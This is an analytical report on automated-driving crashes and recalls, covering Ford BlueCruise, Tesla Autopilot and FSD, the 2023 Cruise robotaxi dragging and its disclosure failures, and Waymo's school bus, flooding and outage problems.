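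Ford had not designed the camera system to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. The Mach-E has a separate drowsiness detector, but it relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it does not work in hands-free mode, when a sleepy driver may need it most.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating organisation, already expects stricter monitoring. The system should alert drivers when they look away for three seconds, or when their glances away add up to ten seconds within any 30. That count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so this rule would probably have triggered an alert unless he had looked at the road long enough to reset the count. Euro NCAP also requires systems to detect a phone held near the top of the wheel.

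More alerts may not be enough, because the driver had already received two. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cites a 2024 study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that drivers adapted to such safeguards by learning the sequence of alerts and using the gaps between them to do other things.

### The Autopilot recall and the Benavides verdict

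In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot after 11 crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. By the time the agency closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In more than half of the crashes with enough detail to judge, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact.

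By then Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. In its recall filing of December 2023, Tesla said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks when a driver switched on Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could temporarily lose access to Autosteer.

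NHTSA closed the investigation and, in the same month, opened another into whether the recall had worked. Cars had crashed after receiving the update, and the agency's initial tests had raised doubts about the remedy. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped the cruise control from braking. In the lawsuit that followed, a Miami jury considered Tesla's share of the blame. Tesla argued that the driver was solely responsible. Lawyers for Benavides Leon's family argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on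 roads it could not handle.

In August 2025 the jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver and one-third to Tesla. It found Tesla liable for about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla called the verdict wrong, asked the trial judge to overturn it and said it would appeal. The verdict is evidence of one jury's view of Tesla's duty to other road users, but it does not establish that the car could have detected the junction in time or that a stricter version of Autopilot would have prevented the crash.

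### Full Self-Driving and the crash in Katy

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is still partial automation, but it does more than Autopilot, including turning at junctions and responding to traffic lights. Some of its reported failures are less common with a highway system. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million cars over reports of Teslas running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) cites 58 reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A year earlier, the agency had opened a similar investigation after four crashes in poor visibility.

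A car that drives well through a hundred junctions and then runs a red light is hard to supervise. The driver has to notice within a second or two that the car is not slowing down, even though it has usually behaved correctly at junctions. Bainbridge thought designers should not rely on people for this sort of sudden takeover.

The software may have contributed little to the crash that drew the most attention in 2026. On 19 June, a Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, failed to turn at the junction and crashed into a house. A 76-year-old woman inside died, and the driver had minor injuries. The Associated Press (2026) reported that he told police the self-driving software was on.

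The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) partly supports what the driver said. He had engaged Full Self-Driving, but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had already given the same explanation. According to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026), he put the speed at 73 mph and said the driver was still pressing the pedal after the crash.

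The pedal data explain the speed, but not why the driver pressed the accelerator. He might have mistaken it for the brake, for example. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, the local news site Covering Katy reported. The woman's family is suing Tesla, partly on the grounds that the car should have detected the end of the road and stopped. The Benavides jury heard a similar argument and held Tesla partly responsible, even though the driver in that case also had his foot on the accelerator. In Katy, however, the driver had the pedal fully down, and the software would have had to override him to stop the car. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its final report may take until 2028.

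Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance and in which about two dozen people died, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly crashes from federal filings, whose public versions are redacted. As the Katy crash shows, a filing that lists the system as engaged does not establish that it caused the crash.

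### Warnings and driver responsibility

Manufacturers argue that the driver is in charge and that they make this clear. Ford tells drivers in its manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." The NTSB agrees that the driver is in charge, and it blamed the driver first in both BlueCruise crashes. It also credits Ford with using a camera and limiting hands-free driving to approved highways, measures that together go further than those in the Teslas it investigated earlier. IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors.

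But a warning in a manual has little effect once the car has driven itself well for months. In an IIHS survey that the NTSB cites, owners of partially automated cars from all three manufacturers studied said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on. The share who were comfortable treating it as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by manufacturer. People read similar warnings but had very different ideas of what the car could do, so design and marketing probably matter more than the wording of the warnings.

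The companies also say that automation makes driving safer. Tesla publishes figures showing that its cars travel several times further between crashes on Autopilot than the average American car does. That comparison is weak, because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. Homendy warned manufacturers to be "very careful with these claims." There is good evidence for automatic emergency braking, which, combined with collision warnings, halved rear-end crashes in an IIHS study. But a 2024 IIHS study found that Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash avoidance features. Those cars were 2013 to 2019 models, and newer systems may do better. Homendy uses adaptive cruise control in her own Subaru but leaves lane centring off because, she said, "I will get distracted."

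A manufacturer could instead design the system to give drivers something to do. Some systems share the steering with the driver and keep the car less precisely centred in its lane, and research the NTSB cites suggests that this keeps drivers more engaged. However, this approach requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and Ford sells hands-free driving by subscription.

The NTSB asked Ford to make its cameras count repeated short glances and recognise phones in the line of sight. It also asked the company to allow less speeding and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, since drivers can currently switch the braking off. These recommendations cover new vehicles only, and the board cannot force Ford to follow them.

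The NTSB also wants every car with partial automation to record what the system was doing and to notify the manufacturer of a serious crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes to NHTSA under the reporting order for partial automation. Tesla, whose cars transmit crash data automatically, reported 2,439. NHTSA had planned to propose adding automation data to the rules for crash recorders, but dropped the plan in 2025.

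## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, 2023

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Chevrolet Bolt taxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The robotaxi had nobody on board, whereas the cars in the earlier crashes all had someone in the driver's seat who could have braked. The robotaxi hit her, stopped for a fraction of a second, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 m) with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

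Most of what the public knows about the crash comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and released. In a technical annex, the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructs the crash from the car's logs and video. Cruise blacked out much of the annex, and Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, describes Exponent as known for working with defendants. The times and speeds are probably sound because they come from the car's records, but Exponent's judgements about what anyone could have avoided deserve more caution.

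### The two impacts

The Nissan and the robotaxi were waiting side by side at a red light on the edge of Market Street, the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. When the light turned green, both drove straight across. On the far side, the woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic blocking her way. The Nissan's driver hit her and later fled.

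| Seconds from robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) short of the point of impact |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Robotaxi begins to brake and steer right |
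| 0 | 18.6 | Robotaxi hits her |
| 0.23 | – | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | Robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | – | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 5.8 | – | Software registers a wheel problem and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | 0 | Robotaxi stops for good |

### Could the robotaxi have avoided her?

The woman landed in front of the robotaxi 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the software had to request braking by that moment to avoid touching her. The software requested braking about half a second later. A request earlier in that half second could have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

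The robotaxi would have had more time to stop if it had reacted before she landed. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and by Exponent's figures, a robotaxi that started braking within 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact would have stopped short of her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to that impact. Exponent's view of human drivers is better supported. It assumes that they take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have had a chance of stopping in time.

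The software had enough information to drive cautiously. It had tracked the woman since she was on the pavement, before she reached the junction. At least 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But it compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own route and did not check for collisions between other road users. After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It finally braked because something it could not identify was in the lane.

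Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, independently reviewed the same evidence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up while the woman was crossing its lane. The software had correctly predicted that she would be clear in time, but California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, and a slower car would have had more room to stop.

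Some Cruise employees thought it unreasonable to expect the software to foresee a pedestrian flying over from the next lane. This is partly fair, since where she would land was very hard to predict. But a rule to brake whenever a pedestrian is hit nearby would have been enough, without any need for that prediction.

### Why it drove on

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or made it pull over. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the response depended on what the car had hit, which side of the car had taken the impact, and how severe the impact seemed. A frontal impact with a pedestrian should have made the car do an emergency stop and stay in place. The software instead classified the collision as a side impact, which it treated as less severe, and made the car pull over to the edge of the road.

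The software estimated where the impact was from the positions of objects it had been tracking just before. The woman was low on the ground and close to the bumper, so the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, although she was in front of it.

As in Tempe, the software did not recognise the pedestrian as a person at the moment of impact. Exponent found that this did not affect what the robotaxi did next, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. So Cruise had designed the car to drive on by itself after some collisions with people, provided the impact was on the side.

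A mistake in the car's map also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, which was an acceptable place to stop after a side impact. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software tried to move the car to another stopping place. With a correct map, the robotaxi would probably have stayed where it was, even though the software had misidentified the impact location.

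The car's own sensors contradicted this picture in several ways:

- A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs, but did not classify or track them.
- The anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel ran over her.
- Two seconds into the pull-over, the left front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement.
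- The software had been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away who had now disappeared.

None of this led the software to detect that someone was under the car. The robotaxi stopped only because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m).

Pulling over after a scrape with another car is sensible because it clears the lane and makes a second crash less likely. Cruise also had a commercial reason to keep its cars moving, because San Francisco officials and residents had complained about robotaxis that stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Engineers call the goal of pulling over a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that a stop can be given this name without the risk being minimal. Getting out of traffic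 reduces the danger from other vehicles but does not protect a person under the wheels. Even Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

The robotaxi could also have waited for a human. Cruise's remote assistance staff, who advised its driverless cars from a centre in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them later told a colleague, "You could see and hear the bumps." *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for their confirmation would have prevented the dragging. Cruise's software waited only a twentieth of a second before driving on, although it had little to gain from hurrying, whereas Uber's software in Tempe had delayed necessary braking for a full second.

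### What Cruise told the press and regulators

Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise's managers spent the night trying to correct this, and Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any of them knew about the dragging at that point. At 3:45 am an engineer posted on an internal channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Senior leaders had discussed the dragging by 7 am, and more than 100 employees had heard about it before the company briefed officials later that day.

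Cruise nevertheless kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." It also showed them a video that ended at the moment of impact. Leaders had considered correcting the company's public statement, but decided changing it would damage their credibility. *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October, after a local politician had described it.

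Cruise planned to show regulators a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions. The employee who played it was at home with a poor internet connection. During the meeting with NHTSA, the picture kept freezing or going blank, and once he paused it at the impact and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although notes from a preparatory meeting called it the "biggest issue". Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon.

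The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, denies having seen the second movement at its meeting. Most of the Cruise employees who attended remembered playing the full video, and a forensic check of the computer was inconclusive. The DMV did not receive a copy until 13 October. At another meeting on 3 October, San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials watched the video without interruptions, noticed the movement and asked about it.

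Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, although the agency's crash-reporting order requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. A bad connection does not explain these omissions. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. According to Koopman, Cruise's deputy general counsel and its communications director both approved a draft that omitted it. According to the notes, the same deputy general counsel used the phrase "biggest issue".

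### Intent or poor leadership?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and thought it implausible that the company would hide a video from one agency while sending it to another the same day. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Nobody was in overall charge of the response, and some employees briefed officials without having watched the full video.

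The law firm reached a different conclusion about Cruise's dealings with the press. It found that the company's leaders knew about the dragging and chose not to disclose it to reporters, because they believed they owed reporters less than they owed regulators.

The argument about the video is reasonable, but it does little to excuse the written reports. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. It also heard that employees were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and that one had reportedly said, "we dodged a bullet." It replied that relief afterwards does not prove an earlier plan to deceive, which is true. But in November 2024 Cruise went further than its lawyers had, admitting to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

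### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Two days later Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere. In November it recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless vehicles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

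The other penalties were modest. Cruise offered the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, $75,000 to settle its case, and eventually paid $112,500. It also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports. In December 2024 GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, no cars were running Cruise's software on public roads.

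Koopman thinks the communication failures, more than the crash itself, were arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. Cruise certainly lost the regulators' trust because of them. But half of the DMV's case was about the car, and even if Cruise had disclosed everything on the first morning, it would still have had to explain why its software kept driving with a woman under the car.

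### Moving a car after a crash

Cruise's software had to select a fallback when it had the least information about its situation. The impact had moved the pedestrian it was tracking to where the car's lidar could barely detect her, and the software then proceeded as though its last estimate of her position were reliable. Koopman argues that a car should not move until the location of every pedestrian is clear, including anyone underneath it. This seems right after any collision that may have involved a person, although the stopped car will block a lane, usually for as long as it takes someone to look at a camera.

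Staying still can be dangerous too, for example on a fast road. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might make an emergency stop, and argue that what the car should do next depends on the reason. They also doubt that a remote operator will always choose well. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, the remote operator may have to step in suddenly, perhaps with incomplete data. In San Francisco, though, the remote staff could see and hear enough to know that the car should stay still.

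Cruise's remedy was a narrow change to the software that detects collisions. The company said the new version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. In the recall filing, Cruise did not commit to waiting for human approval after every collision with a pedestrian. It also offered to give the Public Utilities Commission more data on collisions and on stops in a minimal risk condition.

Under European Union rules that predate the crash, a fully automated car may leave a minimal risk condition after such a stop only once its own checks or a human operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1, an international standard published in 2024, always requires human involvement before the car resumes operation. But Kröger and Brettin found no detailed requirements for this step in European, German, Swiss or US federal rules.

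Even the stricter standard might not have prevented the dragging. It applies to a car that has reached a minimal risk condition, and Cruise's software was still pulling the car over to reach one. A rule that covered this case would have to restrict any movement after a collision, including a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe.

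## Waymo robotaxis at school buses, flooded roads and dark traffic lights

In autumn 2025, driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped for school buses in Atlanta and Austin and then drove past them, in some cases while children were getting on or off. None of the cars hit anyone. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco had also stopped correctly and then moved when it should have stayed put, but its software had lost track of a person after a collision, whereas Waymo's had detected the bus and was yielding to it.

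An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. Approaching drivers must stop and wait until the signals end.

The first case to attract attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus and halted. It then edged right to clear the front of the bus, turned left in front of it and drove away along the full length of its left side. It passed close to students who were getting off, and passed both the stop arm and the crossing control arm, a gate on the front bumper that keeps children from walking where the driver cannot see them. NHTSA learned of the incident from a news report and opened an investigation on 17 October.

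### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explained in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that the fault involved two of the software's rules. One required the car to stay stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The other required it to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, so a robotaxi should make room if it is blocking a bus that is trying to pull out.

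These rules seldom conflict, because a bus stays still while children board, but the software has to predict this correctly. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version with a different method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With this version, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on to get out of the way, because the software had determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo does not describe the wrong predictions in the filing, but presumably the software predicted that the bus would pull away.

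The rule about priority vehicles was older than the August release and, according to Waymo, had never caused this behaviour before. So the specification was probably already flawed, because it allowed keeping out of the way to take priority over staying stopped. This did no harm until the new predictions brought the two requirements into conflict.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the new software |
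| Mid-September | The release reaches much of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus, then drives on with the stop arm still out |
| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers study a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the next regular release |
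| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case. It may be the Atlanta incident, which happened on the same day, although NHTSA describes that car as stopping rather than slowing. Waymo decided to send out the fix more than five weeks later, and its cars kept driving around school buses in the meantime.

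The fix gives waiting for a school bus priority over moving out of another vehicle's way. Waymo does not mention correcting the predictions themselves, so the software may still wrongly infer that a car is blocking the bus, but the car should now stay where it is. This is probably a better repair than correcting the predictions alone, since a later update could change the predictions again.

### A hundred million miles of earlier driving

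NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles (160 million km) by July 2025, before the August release, and were adding about two million a week.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman argues that Waymo has a problem whether its cars' behaviour around school buses was long-standing or new. If the cars had been passing school buses all along, the company either did not know or did not act. If the behaviour was new, Waymo's pre-release checks missed it, and different software drove the earlier miles. Waymo says it was new. In October, NHTSA thought earlier incidents were very likely, though it had only one case to examine at the time.

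Most of the driving presumably stays the same from one software version to the next, so the earlier safety record is still useful after an update. It is much weaker evidence about rare situations. A car may drive for days without meeting a bus that is loading children, so a new fault in how it handles such buses would have little effect on the overall crash rate. To find the fault before release, engineers would have to test that situation specifically, for example by making a simulated car wait in traffic for the whole time a school bus is stopped.

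### Violations after the fix

Many of the known cases come from Austin, where school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the city's school district that it had updated its software to solve the problem. The district replied on 20 November that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. According to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, the district put the average at 1.5 a week and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused.

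Four days later Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had suspended service at those hours and whether it planned a recall. Her email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), is in NHTSA's public file. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that when Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said its recent fixes were sufficient and it would keep operating.

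The five violations in the district's letter are weak evidence that the fix had failed, because Waymo only began installing it on 5 November and some cars did not have it until the 17th. Later violations are harder to explain this way. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials pointed to at least three incidents after the 17th. The district told CBS News (2025) that it had issued its 20th citation by 1 December. School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

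The original fault was probably never the only reason Waymo's cars passed school buses. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, the last from 14 November, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven were not among Waymo's 12. One or two violations may have happened after the 14th, and Waymo may have failed to match some citations to the fault, but the gap seems too large for these explanations to account for all of it.

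Billy Riggs, who directs a research programme on automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, looked into the Austin cases. He told KQED, for *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, that they were "not precisely the same" and that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them. He added that the fleet "shouldn't repeat the same error twice" because Waymo can send corrections to every car. The number of Austin cases fits his first point better than his second, and even if no error was repeated, the result was the same for children at a bus stop.

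### The remote assistant's answer

One of the later violations had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the weather was clear.

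An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went past before a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

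As far as the preliminary report shows, the fault in the recall played no part in this incident. The car had stopped correctly and stayed still while it waited for an answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave the wrong answer. The video may have been poor, or the assistant may have answered too quickly. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

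The design also relied too much on one person's answer. It sent the car past children after one wrong "No", when a mistaken "Yes" would only have delayed it by perhaps a minute. Waymo could require a second person to confirm a "No", or keep the car still while its own cameras detect a stop arm.

Waymo's car waited for a human before moving, as critics had argued Cruise's robotaxi should have done. Waiting helps only if the human has a clear view of the scene and enough time to understand it. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, a remote assistant who connects to a car at the roadside has no chance to get a feel for the situation first.

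In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria by which the software or a remote assistant could decide to pass one.

### NHTSA's recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, and that it would look for the causes of those later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The same article reports six violations recorded by schools in Atlanta,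 in addition to the 19 in Austin.

Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo knows how many incidents "most" refers to. The agency treated the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about query RQ26006. The August software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo completed the fix, while the period since then has lasted up to a year, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped by half. Publicity may also have led more people to report what they saw.

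Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). If so, this is a considerable improvement. There were roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November. At Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, Waymo would have received about 30 citations in that time.

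The claim has limits, because it comes from Waymo and because a car is cited only if a camera or a police officer catches it. It is also weak evidence that the recall fix worked. Waymo had finished installing the fix in November 2025, so if the citations stopped only in March, something the company did later may have stopped them.

### Comparison with human drivers

Human drivers often pass school buses illegally too. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, one was a robotaxi. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people commit this violation before deciding on the recall.

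Koopman estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, but he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure and does not show the calculation. He also points out that only 2% of human drivers caught by Austin's cameras offend again, and that a person with dozens of violations would probably have lost their licence.

Comparing Waymo with one bad driver is a little unfair, because its fleet covers two million miles a week, as much as about 8,000 average American motorists driving roughly 250 miles each. A better comparison would divide the violations by the number of times a vehicle encountered a stopped school bus, which NHTSA's December letter asked Waymo to report for every car. It would also need the same rate for human drivers on the same streets.

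Koopman's argument about repetition is stronger. A fine usually changes the behaviour of the person who receives it, but a citation to one robotaxi changes nothing until Waymo's engineers find the cause. Until then, every car with the same software can make the same mistake. A correct fix then reaches the whole fleet within days, faster than anyone could correct thousands of human drivers.

Koopman notes that the reports from Atlanta depended on people happening to see a violation, while Austin had its cameras. A city without such cameras could have just as many violations and record far fewer. The main reported injury to a child near a school in this period happened in a separate collision, in Santa Monica in January 2026, which involved no school bus.

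### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled its 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation cars because on faster roads they might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car that enters deep water can go out of control.

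The recall covers systems going back to March 2022, so this fault may have existed for four years before a flooded road exposed it. As far as the filing shows, no update introduced it.

Here the software recognised the danger but responded too weakly, whereas in Tempe and San Francisco it had failed to recognise what was in front of the car. Waymo gives no reason in the filing. Slowing may have seemed a reasonable compromise, since a wet patch that looks deep is often only a puddle, and a car that stops suddenly on a fast road may be hit from behind. Ford had a similar worry about its cars braking for bridges. Slowing is useful if it gives the sensors more time to examine the water, but it does not make deep water safe to enter, so the car has to stop if the doubt remains.

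On the day of the incident, Waymo applied an interim remedy that used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places where flooding was more likely. The remedy did not make the cars stop for floodwater. It relied on Waymo knowing in advance where floods would occur, so a car could still have driven into a sudden flood on a road that Waymo had not excluded. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May.

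The speed of this response makes Waymo's refusal in Austin harder to justify. On the day of a single incident with an empty car, the company restricted where its whole fleet could drive, but after 19 violations around schoolchildren it would not keep its cars off the road for a few hours each school day. The school restriction would have lost Waymo more business, because it would have applied every school morning and afternoon rather than only in bad weather. But Waymo had cheaper options. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking apps to steer the cars away from buses.

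In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, Miller reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026).

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at the junctions with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross. Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them, Fortune (2025) reported. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

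Waymo's software was supposed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where each driver halts and then takes a turn. But a car could also request confirmation from remote assistance that it was safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in these requests delayed the replies, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). These crossings show that the rule often worked, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of cars that got stuck.

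Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose five assistants each need 15 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send five requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut raises that to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes for an answer, possibly while blocking a junction.

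The power cut put many cars in difficulty at once because their software made them all respond to a dark signal in the same way. Five assistants would have been plenty if the cars had got into difficulty independently. Duplicate sensors are similarly less useful as backups when one cause can make them fail together.

Stopped cars also make the problem worse. Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a remote assistant could correctly tell a car to go when it had no room to move. Someone might have to free a particular car first, which is hard to organise when the software and the remote assistants treat each car as a separate case.

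In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. Those conditions affected human drivers too, and the robotaxis were certainly not the only cause of the jams. But Waymo was responsible for the shortage of remote assistance. Its confirmation requests had become a bottleneck as the fleet grew. The company said it had introduced them as a precaution when its service was new and was now adapting them to its current scale, according to a passage quoted in *Waymo lessons from the PG&E outage in San Francisco*.

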